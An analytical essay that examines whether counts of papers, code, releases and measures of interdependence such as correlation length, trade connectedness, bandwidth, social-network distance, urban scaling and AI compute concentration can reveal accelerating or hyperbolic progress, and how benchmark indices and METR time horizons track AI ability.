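They did not try a hyperbola, but the literature doubled fastest during the Industrial Revolution, which is evidence against one. A curve that flattens towards a ceiling fitted much worse than a single exponential for all publications combined, but slightly better for the physical and technical sciences.

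The estimated growth rate also depends on the database. An earlier analysis by two of the three researchers used only the Web of Science database, covered 1980 to 2012, and found growth of 2.96 per cent a year. At that rate, the literature grows by a factor of 1.16 over five years, compared with 1.28 at the rate for 1952–2018.

A cumulative count includes all past output, so it obscures recent changes. If the total number of papers normally grew by 5 per cent a year, and the world published twice as many as expected in one year, the total would end that year only about 5 per cent above its trend. Monthly counts of new papers show such changes immediately. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals accept them, dates every submission. Anyone can count last month's papers on a topic, as the half-joking singularity post did for "emergent" behaviour.

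Even before language models, the number of papers mostly reflected the number of people writing them. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study of more than 40,000 scientists that found no overall rise in papers per scientist over the twentieth century, after adjusting for the growing number of co-authors. Progress per researcher, however, seems to have fallen. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated in 2020 that sustaining Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If those researchers published at a steady rate, each doubling of transistors per chip now comes with 18 times as many papers.

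### What happens when writing gets cheaper

A simple model shows how falling costs inflate a count. Suppose researchers write every paper that is worth more than the cost of producing it, c. Suppose also that the number of possible papers worth more than v is proportional to 1/v^a, where a is greater than 1. Then:

number of papers ∝ 1/c^a

average value of a paper ∝ c

total value ∝ 1/c^(a−1)

If a is 1.5 and the cost falls tenfold, researchers write 32 times as many papers. The average paper is worth a tenth as much, so the total value rises only 3.2-fold. For any a, the count overstates the growth in total value by the factor by which the cost fell. The model leaves out that journals reject papers and researchers can run out of ideas, but it explains why the average quality of papers can fall as their number rises.

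Language models seem to have raised the number of papers. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues studied about two million preprints posted between 2018 and mid-2024. They used the wording of abstracts to detect when scientists had started writing with a language model, and compared their output with that of similar scientists who had not. The users posted about a third more papers on arXiv and over 50 per cent more on two other servers, one for biology and one for social science. Scientists with more to publish may have been more likely to use the tools, so the comparison could overstate the effect.

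If AI tools let every scientist write a third more papers, the annual number of papers would rise by as much as it used to in about six years. A trend fitted while the tools were spreading would show rapid growth, but the rapid growth would end once every scientist had them.

Book publishing has changed more. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a finding that language models tripled new book releases on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

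### 722 papers in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers based on the work of an unreleased model. A mathematician who wrote two papers a year would take 361 years to write that many. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computation behind the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

The size of the release depends on what one counts:

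| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Papers posted | 722 |
| Papers left after withdrawals the next day | 719 |
| Problems solved or advanced | 372 |
| Theorems with some computer-checkable code | 290 |
| Theorems whose code states the paper's main result | about 252 |

OpenAI withdrew three preprints because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Papers that build on one another are not independent units, since several can come from one good idea or fail because of one mistake.

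The last two rows concern Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language, reports that about 38 of the 290 theorems have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and it plans to add more code. The last two figures could therefore rise without any new mathematics.

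None of these counts distinguishes a conjecture that had been open for 66 years from a minor result. They also depend on how many problems OpenAI decided to try. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, so it solved or advanced about 9 per cent of them. With 8,000 problems of similar difficulty, it would have produced about 1,400 papers without being any better at mathematics.

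OpenAI also decided where and when to publish. It put the papers on GitHub, so a count of arXiv submissions or journal articles would have missed them. A count that included them would assign all 722 to October, regardless of when the model did the work. A paper used to be a rough measure of months of human effort. In this release, the number of papers also reflected OpenAI's choice of problems, its spending on computation and how it divided the results into papers.

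### From lines of code to releases

Code can be counted in several units. Programmers write lines, then save related changes together as a commit. In a pull request, a programmer asks colleagues to review a set of changes and merge them into the main program, which is kept in a repository. A release is a version packaged for people to use.

Lines of code have the longest record of rapid growth. Amit Deshpande and Dirk Riehle found in 2008 that the amount of open-source code was doubling about every 14 months, while the scientific literature takes 14 years to double. If papers and code were added together, as Valentin2026 suggested, the total would soon depend almost entirely on code. GitHub reported nearly a billion commits in 2025, about 25 per cent more than the year before. This doesn't show that programming has slowed down, because commits and lines of code are different units.

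Much of the code on GitHub is copied. In 2017 Cristina Lopes and colleagues examined more than 400 million files there and found only about 85 million distinct ones. Exact copies are easy to remove, but it is harder for a program to recognise code that does the same job but is written differently, which AI tools tend to produce. Counts of public code also miss most work, since about four-fifths of contributions in 2025 were to private repositories, according to GitHub. Such counts would grow if companies merely published old code.

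Demirer and colleagues used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to measure how AI tools affect each unit. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. A comparison group from the same year would have included many developers who were using AI privately. The study covered three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that carry out a task alone. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

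| What is counted | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

After adopting AI tools, developers wrote about 13 times as many lines of code for each release. If all programmers went from using no AI tools to using all three kinds over four years, the number of lines written would double every year on average, while the number of releases would grow by only 7 per cent a year. Neither trend could continue once every programmer used the tools, unless the tools kept improving.

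The gains shrink at each stage because people still have to review the code, decide what to build and launch it. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value this low means that they mostly need each other. For a single stage at which both inputs start at 1 and matter equally, it gives

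output = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

where x is the code coming in and h is human effort. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 per cent. Doubling both inputs doubles output. Releases could therefore start to grow much faster if AI took over the human stages as well.

Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications in four online marketplaces and measured their use by ratings or downloads. The number of new applications accelerated sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, rose more mildly in Google Play and hardly changed on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and the share without even a modest audience went up.

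Use may lag behind production because the new software is poor or because people need time to discover it. People also have only so many hours a day for applications, which limits use but not production. The marketplaces leave out software that companies write for themselves, which may account for much of the benefit.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a software company's private records, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged.

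The company reached that level in the tenth month. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. By this estimate, adopting AI tools raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, when output rose for all developers at once, and the data can't show how much of that rise was due to AI.

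A target gives people a reason to inflate the count, for example by splitting one change into several. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance did. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed steady or fell slightly.

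That proportion is a weak test of quality because it misses faults that nobody has noticed, and human review did not keep pace with the number of pull requests. The number of developers who reviewed code grew only 1.5-fold, while the company's pull requests tripled. The share of pull requests reviewed by people fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which they left written comments fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. He and colleagues conclude that their checks are evidence against gaming but "do not show the value of the added code".

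Spending on the main AI tool also rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. The tool's cost per pull request therefore rose from under $2 to about $19. That is still very little compared with an engineer's salary, so cost would do little to stop a company that wanted to inflate its count of pull requests.

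### A million lines for the same program

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs its creator, Sumner.) The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. The job took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once and writing about 1,300 lines a minute at peak. At list prices it would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

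The new version was meant to behave as much like the old one as possible and had to pass the same tests. It fixed 128 bugs, introduced 19 (since corrected), stopped some serious memory leaks and ran 2 to 5 per cent faster. When Anthropic switched its own coding product to the new version, the product started 10 per cent faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

These are useful improvements, but their measured size depends heavily on what is counted. The translation added 1,009,272 lines in 6,778 commits, all in one pull request that would lead to one release. Bun's developers added more lines in those 11 days than in the previous five years, but the work would count as only one release, the same as a routine update.

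Line counts are just as misleading in mathematics. Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, about 24 times the length of the original Bun codebase. Xena reports that checking the proof exhausted the memory of an ordinary machine and required a computer with 500 gigabytes of memory. A shorter proof of the same theorem would be easier to check and more useful to mathematicians, but would reduce the count.

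### The share that AI writes

Some forecasters track the share of code that AI writes instead of the total amount of code. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that by the end of 2024 programmers in the United States were writing around a third of new software functions with AI support. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million Python contributions. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI's share of pull requests, measured by a label the company attached, rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent by April 2026. Alphabet put AI's share of new code at Google at half.

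These figures don't form a series, because each has a different unit and a different definition of AI-written. The unit alone can change the share substantially. If AI writes half of a program's functions and uses three times as many lines for each as people do, it writes 75 per cent of the lines. A label may also count a change as AI's work whether a person planned every detail or only typed a one-sentence request.

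The share of code written by AI can't exceed 100 per cent. Plotting the ratio of AI-written to human-written code partly solves this, because the ratio has no ceiling and can keep growing exponentially. When the share rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the ratio rises from 9 to 99. But at such high shares the ratio is very sensitive to errors. If the true share is 98 per cent instead of 99, the ratio is 49 instead of 99. A company could also raise the ratio by having AI write more code that nobody needs.

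### Can a count allow for quality?

Release counts have been inflated less than counts of the other units that producers control. But a developer can put a new version number on a trivial change, and an AI agent could do the same every hour. Releases have stayed scarce because people still review and launch most software, though that may change as automated review grows.

Use by other people is harder to inflate, although companies can fake downloads. But it takes longer to measure. Lines of code are visible the day someone publishes them, while the marketplace measure takes three months and citations to a scientific paper take years to build up. If training compute for the largest language models keeps growing fivefold a year, it rises 1.5-fold in three months and 125-fold in three years. A forecaster who waited three years for citations would therefore be judging the output of long-outdated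 systems.

Weighting each paper or program by its cost would cancel out the inflation in the simple model above. But the number of papers multiplied by the cost of each is total spending, which measures input rather than output.

Checking whether work is correct is more practical, at least in mathematics and programming. Lean can verify a proof of any length, and Bun's tests make over a million checks. People still have to confirm that the computer has checked the right thing. The company Axiom recently had an AI system prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The file that states this theorem draws on over 250,000 lines of code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Xena reports having met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully, and considers the successful proof by far the best evidence that the definitions are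 right.

Correct work can still be unimportant, and no program can yet reliably measure importance. Experts could grade a random sample of papers each year. With 400 papers, they could estimate the share that meets a fixed standard to within about 5 percentage points, however many papers were produced. This would be affordable and would show whether average importance was falling as the count rose. Sampling would work badly if most of the value came from a few papers. If one paper in a thousand were a major advance, a sample of 400 would have a 67 per cent chance of containing none.

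## Measures of interdependence

The first post predicted that the interdependence of people who live far apart would grow towards infinity, but none of Valentin2026's five candidates measures it. The counterpart of this interdependence in physics is the correlation length, roughly the greatest distance at which two parts of a material still noticeably influence each other.

### Correlation length

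In a piece of iron, each atom is a tiny magnet that tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat disturbs the alignment. Far above the critical temperature, an atom's direction is a poor guide to the directions of atoms more than a few places away. Nearer the critical temperature, atoms that have lined up with their neighbours affect others further on, and the clusters that point the same way get larger. The correlation between two atoms a distance r apart falls roughly as

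exp(−r/ξ)

where ξ is the correlation length. If ξ is 10 atoms, the correlation at a distance of 100 atoms is about 0.00005. If ξ is 100 atoms, it is 0.37. At the critical temperature itself, as *Geometry of quantum phase transitions* (2019) explains, correlation falls only as a power of distance. No particular distance then marks the end of the influence, and ξ is infinite. The forces between neighbours haven't become any stronger, but their effects now travel much further.

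In a real material, ξ can't exceed the size of the sample. A centimetre of iron is about 40 million atoms across, so ξ could double 25 times from the width of one atom before reaching that limit.

The correlation length becomes infinite only at continuous phase transitions, such as when a heated magnet loses its magnetism. It stays finite at first-order transitions, according to *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* (2011). *Quantum phase transitions* lists boiling and freezing as first-order transitions, in which the two phases exist side by side, as ice and water do at 0°C. Valentin2026 was therefore wrong to write that the correlation length always becomes infinite near a phase transition, and to give boiling and freezing as the simplest examples.

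If the singularity is more like freezing, rising interdependence would give no warning of its date. Water can stay liquid below its freezing point until a first crystal forms, and a reader of Valentin2026's first post suggested that the first artificial general intelligence might act like that crystal. Its timing could then vary by years even if the conditions for it were already in place.

The analogy holds in one respect: people influence distant strangers through chains of neighbours, as when a rumour or a shortage spreads. But atoms in iron act directly only on nearby atoms, whereas someone in Lagos can phone someone in Lima, so physical distance matters much less for people. There is also no obvious counterpart to temperature. Time doesn't fit the role because it can't be held fixed, whereas a physicist can keep a magnet just above its critical temperature indefinitely. Something other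 than the passage of time would have to push society towards a critical point, and there is nothing in the analogy to show what that would be.

### Total correlation

Total correlation measures interdependence without using distance. For any set of uncertain things X₁, X₂ and so on, it is

total correlation = H(X₁) + H(X₂) + … − H(X₁, X₂, …)

The first terms are the entropies of the individual parts, and the last is their joint entropy, the uncertainty about all of them together. The joint entropy equals the sum of the individual entropies if the parts are independent, and is smaller if some parts give information about others. The table shows this for two fair coins.

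| How the coins are linked | Sum of entropies (bits) | Joint entropy (bits) | Total correlation (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Match 90% of the time | 2 | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| Always match | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Total correlation also detects links that comparisons of pairs miss. Suppose a third coin shows heads whenever two independent fair coins match, and tails whenever they differ. Any two of the three are independent, but any two determine the third. The individual entropies add up to 3 bits and the joint entropy is 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1 bit.

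Nobody can calculate a measure of interdependence based on joint entropy for a society, because joint entropy requires the probability of every combination of states. Thirty people who each make one yes-or-no choice a day have about a billion possible combinations, and a century of daily records would contain fewer than 37,000 observations. With 300 people, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. A society also changes while researchers observe it, so old records don't describe the same system.

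Even a perfectly accurate figure would measure correlation, which can exist without influence. Millions of people watching the same football final shout at the same moments, but most of them don't affect one another.

### Links, effects and single points of failure

Since neither formal measure can be calculated for a society, forecasters must use narrower ones, which measure different things. A network can gain links without any of them mattering much. Existing links can become more important, as when a factory stops keeping spare parts and a late delivery halts production. Many users can also come to depend on one supplier while the number of links stays the same.

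Counting the links between programs and software packages does not measure how far one fault can spread. A package is ready-made code that other programs import, and most packages import others in turn. If 1,000 programs import ten packages each, there are 10,000 links, whether every program has its own ten packages or all of them share the same ten. One faulty package breaks one program in the first case and all 1,000 in the second. In March 2016 a programmer withdrew an 11-line package called left-pad from npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. Thousands of projects, many of which relied on left-pad only through other packages, failed to build until npm restored it hours later.

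Software packages usually list what they import, so researchers can trace the dependencies between them far more completely than friendships or trade. The most useful figure for each package is the share of programs that would fail without it, including programs that import it indirectly. That share cannot exceed 100 per cent, while the number of links between packages can grow without limit. A programmer can raise the number of links by splitting one package into two, and AI might lower it, since an agent can write a short function itself instead of importing one. A falling count would then reflect a change in how programmers work, and would be weak evidence about the rate of progress.

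### Trade and connectedness

The best-known measures of interdependence between countries compare international activity with domestic activity. *DHL Global Connectedness Report 2026* (Altman and Bastian, 2026) combines many such ratios into one index. Trade and capital flows count for 35 per cent each, and flows of information and people for 15 per cent each. A score of 0 per cent means that nothing crosses a border, and 100 per cent means that borders and distance have no effect.

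The index reached a record 25 per cent in 2022 and was still close to that in 2025. DHL, which publishes the report, makes money from international shipping and might prefer a rising figure, so the flat result is fairly credible. Trade in goods and services is close to its record share of world output, but trade in goods has lost share since the 2008 financial crisis while trade in services has gained. Only 3.7 per cent of people live outside their country of birth.

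Ratios are the right way to measure how globalised the world is, but they can hide explosive growth. If AI multiplied both domestic and international activity by ten, the index would stay at 25 per cent. Something like this happened on a small scale in 2025. Investment in AI infrastructure increased trade in semiconductors and network equipment. Goods trade grew at its fastest rate since 2017, excluding the pandemic years, but the index hardly moved.

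The ratio of trade to output has no strict ceiling, because exports count the full value of a product, whereas output counts only the value added at each stage. If a country imports $90 of parts, assembles them and exports the result for $100, it adds only $10 of value, so its exports from that work are ten times its output. Splitting production among more countries therefore raises the ratio even if people end up with the same goods.

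Altman and Bastian also track the average distance that traded goods travel, which is perhaps the closest measure in these data to a correlation length. It was the longest on record in 2025, but it has stayed between 4,200 and 5,200 kilometres since 2001, so it has grown by less than 1 per cent a year on average. If distance stopped mattering to trade altogether, the figure would only roughly double, because two random points on the Earth's surface are on average about 10,000 kilometres apart.

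### Cross-border internet bandwidth

Bandwidth is an absolute amount, so it isn't bounded the way a ratio can be. The research firm TeleGeography estimates the capacity of internet links between countries each year. *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* (Brodsky, 2026) gives the latest total in terabits (trillions of bits) per second. The earlier figures in the table come from *International Internet Bandwidth* (Brodsky, 2025) and two trade-press summaries of the firm's data, *Global Internet bandwidth rose by 28% in 2022, nearing 1 Pbps* (Datacentre Solutions) and *Bad News, Good News for Global Internet Capacity* (Cablefax).

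| Year | Terabits per second | Growth in the year | Doubling time at that rate (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | – | 68% | 1.3 |
| 2012 | 77 | 40% | 2.1 |
| 2022 | 997 | 28% | 2.8 |
| 2025 | 1,835 | 23% | 3.3 |
| 2026 | 2,259 | 23% | 3.3 |

Bandwidth would grow 13-fold in five years at the 2008 rate, but 2.8-fold at the current rate. The doubling time has lengthened, so this growth isn't hyperbolic. Growth in world telecommunication as a whole also slowed after 2007.

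The series leaves out most of the capacity that large technology companies use, because they run private networks alongside the public internet. Mauldin (2025), in *International Bandwidth Demand Surpasses 6.4 Pbps*, includes these networks and puts total use in 2024 at 6,400 terabits per second. Content and cloud companies, chiefly Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, accounted for almost three-quarters of it, up from less than half in 2016. This total is growing faster than public internet bandwidth, but its growth has also slowed, from 45 per cent in 2020 to 29 per cent in 2024.

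Traffic is also a poor measure of dependence. Companies store copies of popular films near their viewers, which reduces international traffic but not the viewers' reliance on foreign studios. AI makes this mismatch larger because text takes so little data. An answer of 1,000 tokens is about 5 kilobytes, less than a hundredth of what one second of high-definition video typically needs, so a hospital could rely on a foreign AI model for every diagnosis and barely affect the bandwidth figures. Network operators told TeleGeography that AI had not yet caused a surge in public internet traffic, although Brodsky cites a study in which AI traffic on fixed networks grew 90 per cent in 2025 from a very low base.

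### Steps between people

Distance in a social network is the smallest number of friendships that connect two people. Friends are one step apart, and friends of friends are two. Backstrom, Boldi and colleagues (2011), in *Four Degrees of Separation*, estimated the average for all active Facebook users, and Facebook's *Three and a half degrees of separation* (2016) updated it. (Both titles count the people in between, which is one fewer than the number of steps.)

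| Date | Users | Average number of friends | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | 56 million | 76 | 5.28 |
| January 2009 | 139 million | 89 | 5.26 |
| January 2010 | 332 million | 113 | 5.06 |
| January 2011 | 562 million | 169 | 4.81 |
| May 2011 | 721 million | 190 | 4.74 |
| February 2016 | 1.59 billion | – | 4.57 |

The average distance between Facebook users fell by about half a step between January 2009 and May 2011, then by less than a fifth of a step over almost five years. Much of the early fall came from people joining Facebook and recording friendships they already had. In Italy the average dropped from 10.25 to 3.89 between 2007 and 2011, largely because hardly any Italians were on the site in 2007.

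Adding friends shortens these distances very slowly. If n people have k friends each, chosen at random, the average number of steps is roughly

ln(n)/ln(k)

For Facebook in 2011, this gives 20.4/5.2, or 3.9. The real figure is higher because people's friends tend to know one another. To halve the result, everyone would need 190² friends, or 36,100, but Facebook allowed at most 5,000.

The answer also depends on what counts as a link. Backstrom and colleagues cite a study of 180 million Microsoft Messenger users that linked two people only if they had exchanged messages during a particular month. The average distance between users was 6.6 steps. A Facebook friendship may involve no contact for years, so the Facebook network shows possible routes for influence better than actual influence.

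Most of these measures have little room left to grow. The next table shows how many times each could still double, or halve in the case of steps, before reaching its limit.

| Measure | Latest value | Limit | Doublings or halvings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectedness index | 25% | 100% | 2 |
| Average distance of traded goods | up to 5,200 km | about 10,000 km | about 1 |
| Steps between Facebook users | 4.57 | 1 | 2.2 |
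| Cross-border internet bandwidth | 2,259 terabits per second | no fixed limit | – |

The three limited measures have too few doublings left for us to distinguish hyperbolic from exponential growth, whereas the correlation length in a centimetre of iron can double 25 times.

### Cities and the finite-time blow-up

Research on cities takes a different approach and measures what interdependence produces. If people are more productive when they can meet more people, a city's output should rise faster than its population. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, tested this by comparing cities of different sizes with the formula

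Y = Y₀N^β

where N is population, Y is output and Y₀ is a constant. The exponent β was 1.15 for the economic output of Chinese cities, 1.12 for total wages in US cities and 1.27 for new US patents. With an exponent of 1.15, a city twice as large produces 2.22 times as much, or 11 per cent more per person. Infrastructure such as roads and cables had exponents of around 0.8, so larger cities need less of it per person.

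Bettencourt and colleagues then turned the comparison into a theory of growth. Suppose that keeping one person costs R a year, adding one costs E, and a city spends all its output on these two things. Then

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

The population levels off if β is below 1 and grows exponentially if β is exactly 1. If β is above 1 and output more than covers upkeep, the population reaches infinity at a finite date. They estimate that this date is about 50 years away for a city of a million people. With an exponent of 1.15, their formula gives 35 years for a city of 10 million.

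Resources would run out first, so they conclude that a city must either collapse or make a major innovation that resets the equation. Each reset starts from a larger population, so the next one has to come sooner. With β at 1.15, every doubling of the population shortens the interval by 10 per cent. If the population doubled in each cycle, all future cycles together would last about ten times as long as the first. The singularity therefore remains, as an infinite number of innovations that a city must make by a finite date.

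Bettencourt and colleagues support this with the example of New York, whose population grew in successively shorter bursts of accelerating growth separated by slowdowns. But the pattern comes from a few bursts in one city, and the fitted exponent, 1.09, is close to 1.

### How the exponent depends on the map

The time to the blow-up is roughly proportional to 1/(β − 1), so small differences in β have large effects. Cutting β from 1.08 to 1.04 doubles the time if everything else stays the same. *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (2017) found both of these exponents for income in US cities, one for each of two ways of drawing the cities' boundaries.

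Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, tested the effect of boundaries more thoroughly. They divided England and Wales into cities in more than 20,000 ways, by varying the population density that counted as urban, the share of commuters needed to attach a suburb to a city, and the minimum size of a city. Total income was proportional to population under all the definitions, which gives exponential growth and no blow-up. For patents, the exponent was above 1 when they included cities of 10,000 people or more, but with a minimum of 50,000 they could no longer rule out an exponent of 1. Some cities with over 180,000 people had no patents in their data, while Cambridge had far more than expected for its size.

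The US result holds up better than the English one when city boundaries are changed, so large cities may really be more productive in some countries. But the blow-up also requires a single city to follow the curve as it grows. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, tested this separate claim with wages in 363 US metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2015. Comparing the cities with one another in 2006 gave an exponent of 1.13, while following each city through time gave an average exponent of 4 to 5.

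Wages rise over time for reasons unrelated to a city's size, including inflation and new technology, so the second figure doesn't mean that feedback is stronger than Bettencourt and colleagues thought. If a city's population grows 1 per cent a year and its total wages grow 5 per cent, its exponent is about 5, whatever caused wages to rise. Neither exponent isolates the effect of adding people, which the growth equation needs. The equation produces a finite-time blow-up, but no one can say whether that applies to cities until someone measures this effect directly.

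### Dependence on a few AI companies

The best-documented measure of interdependence in AI is the concentration of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. This share cannot double, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent, and it would reach that limit in 2032 if it kept rising at the same pace.

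A combined share also doesn't show how computing power is divided among the five companies. If each owned 14.2 per cent and many small owners held the rest, two randomly chosen units of computing power would have the same owner about 10 per cent of the time. If one company owned 67 per cent and the other four owned 1 per cent each, this would happen about 45 per cent of the time. The combined share is 71 per cent in both cases, but losing the largest owner would be far worse in the second. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone had about a quarter of the world's total, so the real split is uneven, but much less so than in the second case.

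Ownership also differs from control. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so a customer who uses one of their models may depend on the developer, the owner of the data centre and the maker of the chips. Several of the five owners also share a supplier, Nvidia. If Nvidia stopped production, installed chips would keep running, and at first only the growth of computing power would slow. A fault in a widely used model would affect its users immediately.

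Total correlation captures the dependence created when organisations share a model. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different model, and each model fails independently on 1 per cent of days. On average, one hospital has a failure each day, and a day when all 100 fail is practically impossible. If all the hospitals use the same model, the average is still one failure a day, but all 100 fail together about once every 100 days. Total correlation rises from 0 to 8 bits, while the number of hospitals using AI and the average number of failures per year stay the same.

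Using different suppliers may help less than it seems, because most language models learn from much the same web pages and may make the same mistakes. Total correlation can measure this dependence. Suppose two models each answer 10 per cent of a set of questions wrongly. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1 per cent of the questions. If both are wrong on 8 per cent, the total correlation between their errors is 0.26 bits, more than half of the maximum of 0.47. Researchers could repeat the test with new models every year, but the result would have a ceiling, like most of the other measures, and would track the models' similarity rather than their capability.

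## Whether these quantities track what AI systems can do

Most people who read an AI forecast want to know what future systems will be able to do. A trend in chips, data or papers helps them only if they can use it to estimate ability, and checking that estimate requires a separate measure of ability that covers several years. Forecasters mostly use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon.

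### One score from 41 benchmarks

Benchmarks saturate too quickly for any single test to supply a long series. Epoch AI therefore builds the ECI from 41 benchmarks. It assumes that each model has one underlying ability, θ, and that its score on a benchmark, as a fraction of full marks, is

score = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. Models have taken overlapping sets of tests, so Epoch can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together and compare two models that never took the same test.

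Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The best score to date has been rising by 14 points a year and at that rate would reach about 168 in November 2026.

Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on its scale. Lewis objects that the spacing comes from modelling assumptions, as with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same step as going from 85 to 100. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch limits the effect of this by running tests itself and requiring at least four benchmarks per model.

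### Human working time as a scale

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. It pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt each task against the clock, takes the geometric mean of the successful times, and runs each AI model on the same task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* then fits this curve:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

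Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and α and β are constants for that model. The time horizon is the task length at which p is 50 per cent, or 2^(α/β) minutes. With α = 4 and β = 0.5, the horizon is 256 minutes, while p reaches 80 per cent only when tasks are as short as 37 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Models usually finish much faster, so the horizon isn't the length of time a model can work alone. The model's chance of success on such tasks is about even on average, but it varies from task to task. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

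Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures for several recent models, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (hours) | 80% horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 49 (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 66 (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 70 (27–170) |

METR's 50 per cent time horizon doubled from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, but the 80 per cent horizon hardly changed. The confidence intervals on these estimates are wide because the best models now complete most of the tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

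METR added much longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

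### How far to trust the horizon

Human timings are scarce for the long tasks that now matter most. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, introduced in January 2026, uses a set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. In the January revision, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15. The horizon rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5 and fell by 57 per cent for one version of GPT-4, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Over five years, growth at the faster rate would produce a horizon about seven times as long.

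The growth rate is much steadier when the tasks are held fixed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how the human timings were treated and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, that bias could change the doubling time too, but this has not been tested.

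Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether each doubling of the time horizon means the same amount of progress. They modeled the relationship between a task's difficulty for AI and the logarithm of human completion time as a flexible curve instead of a straight line, which predicted held-out results better. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Leading models passed through this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, so the growth in their time horizons over those years probably overstates, in part, their gain in ability.

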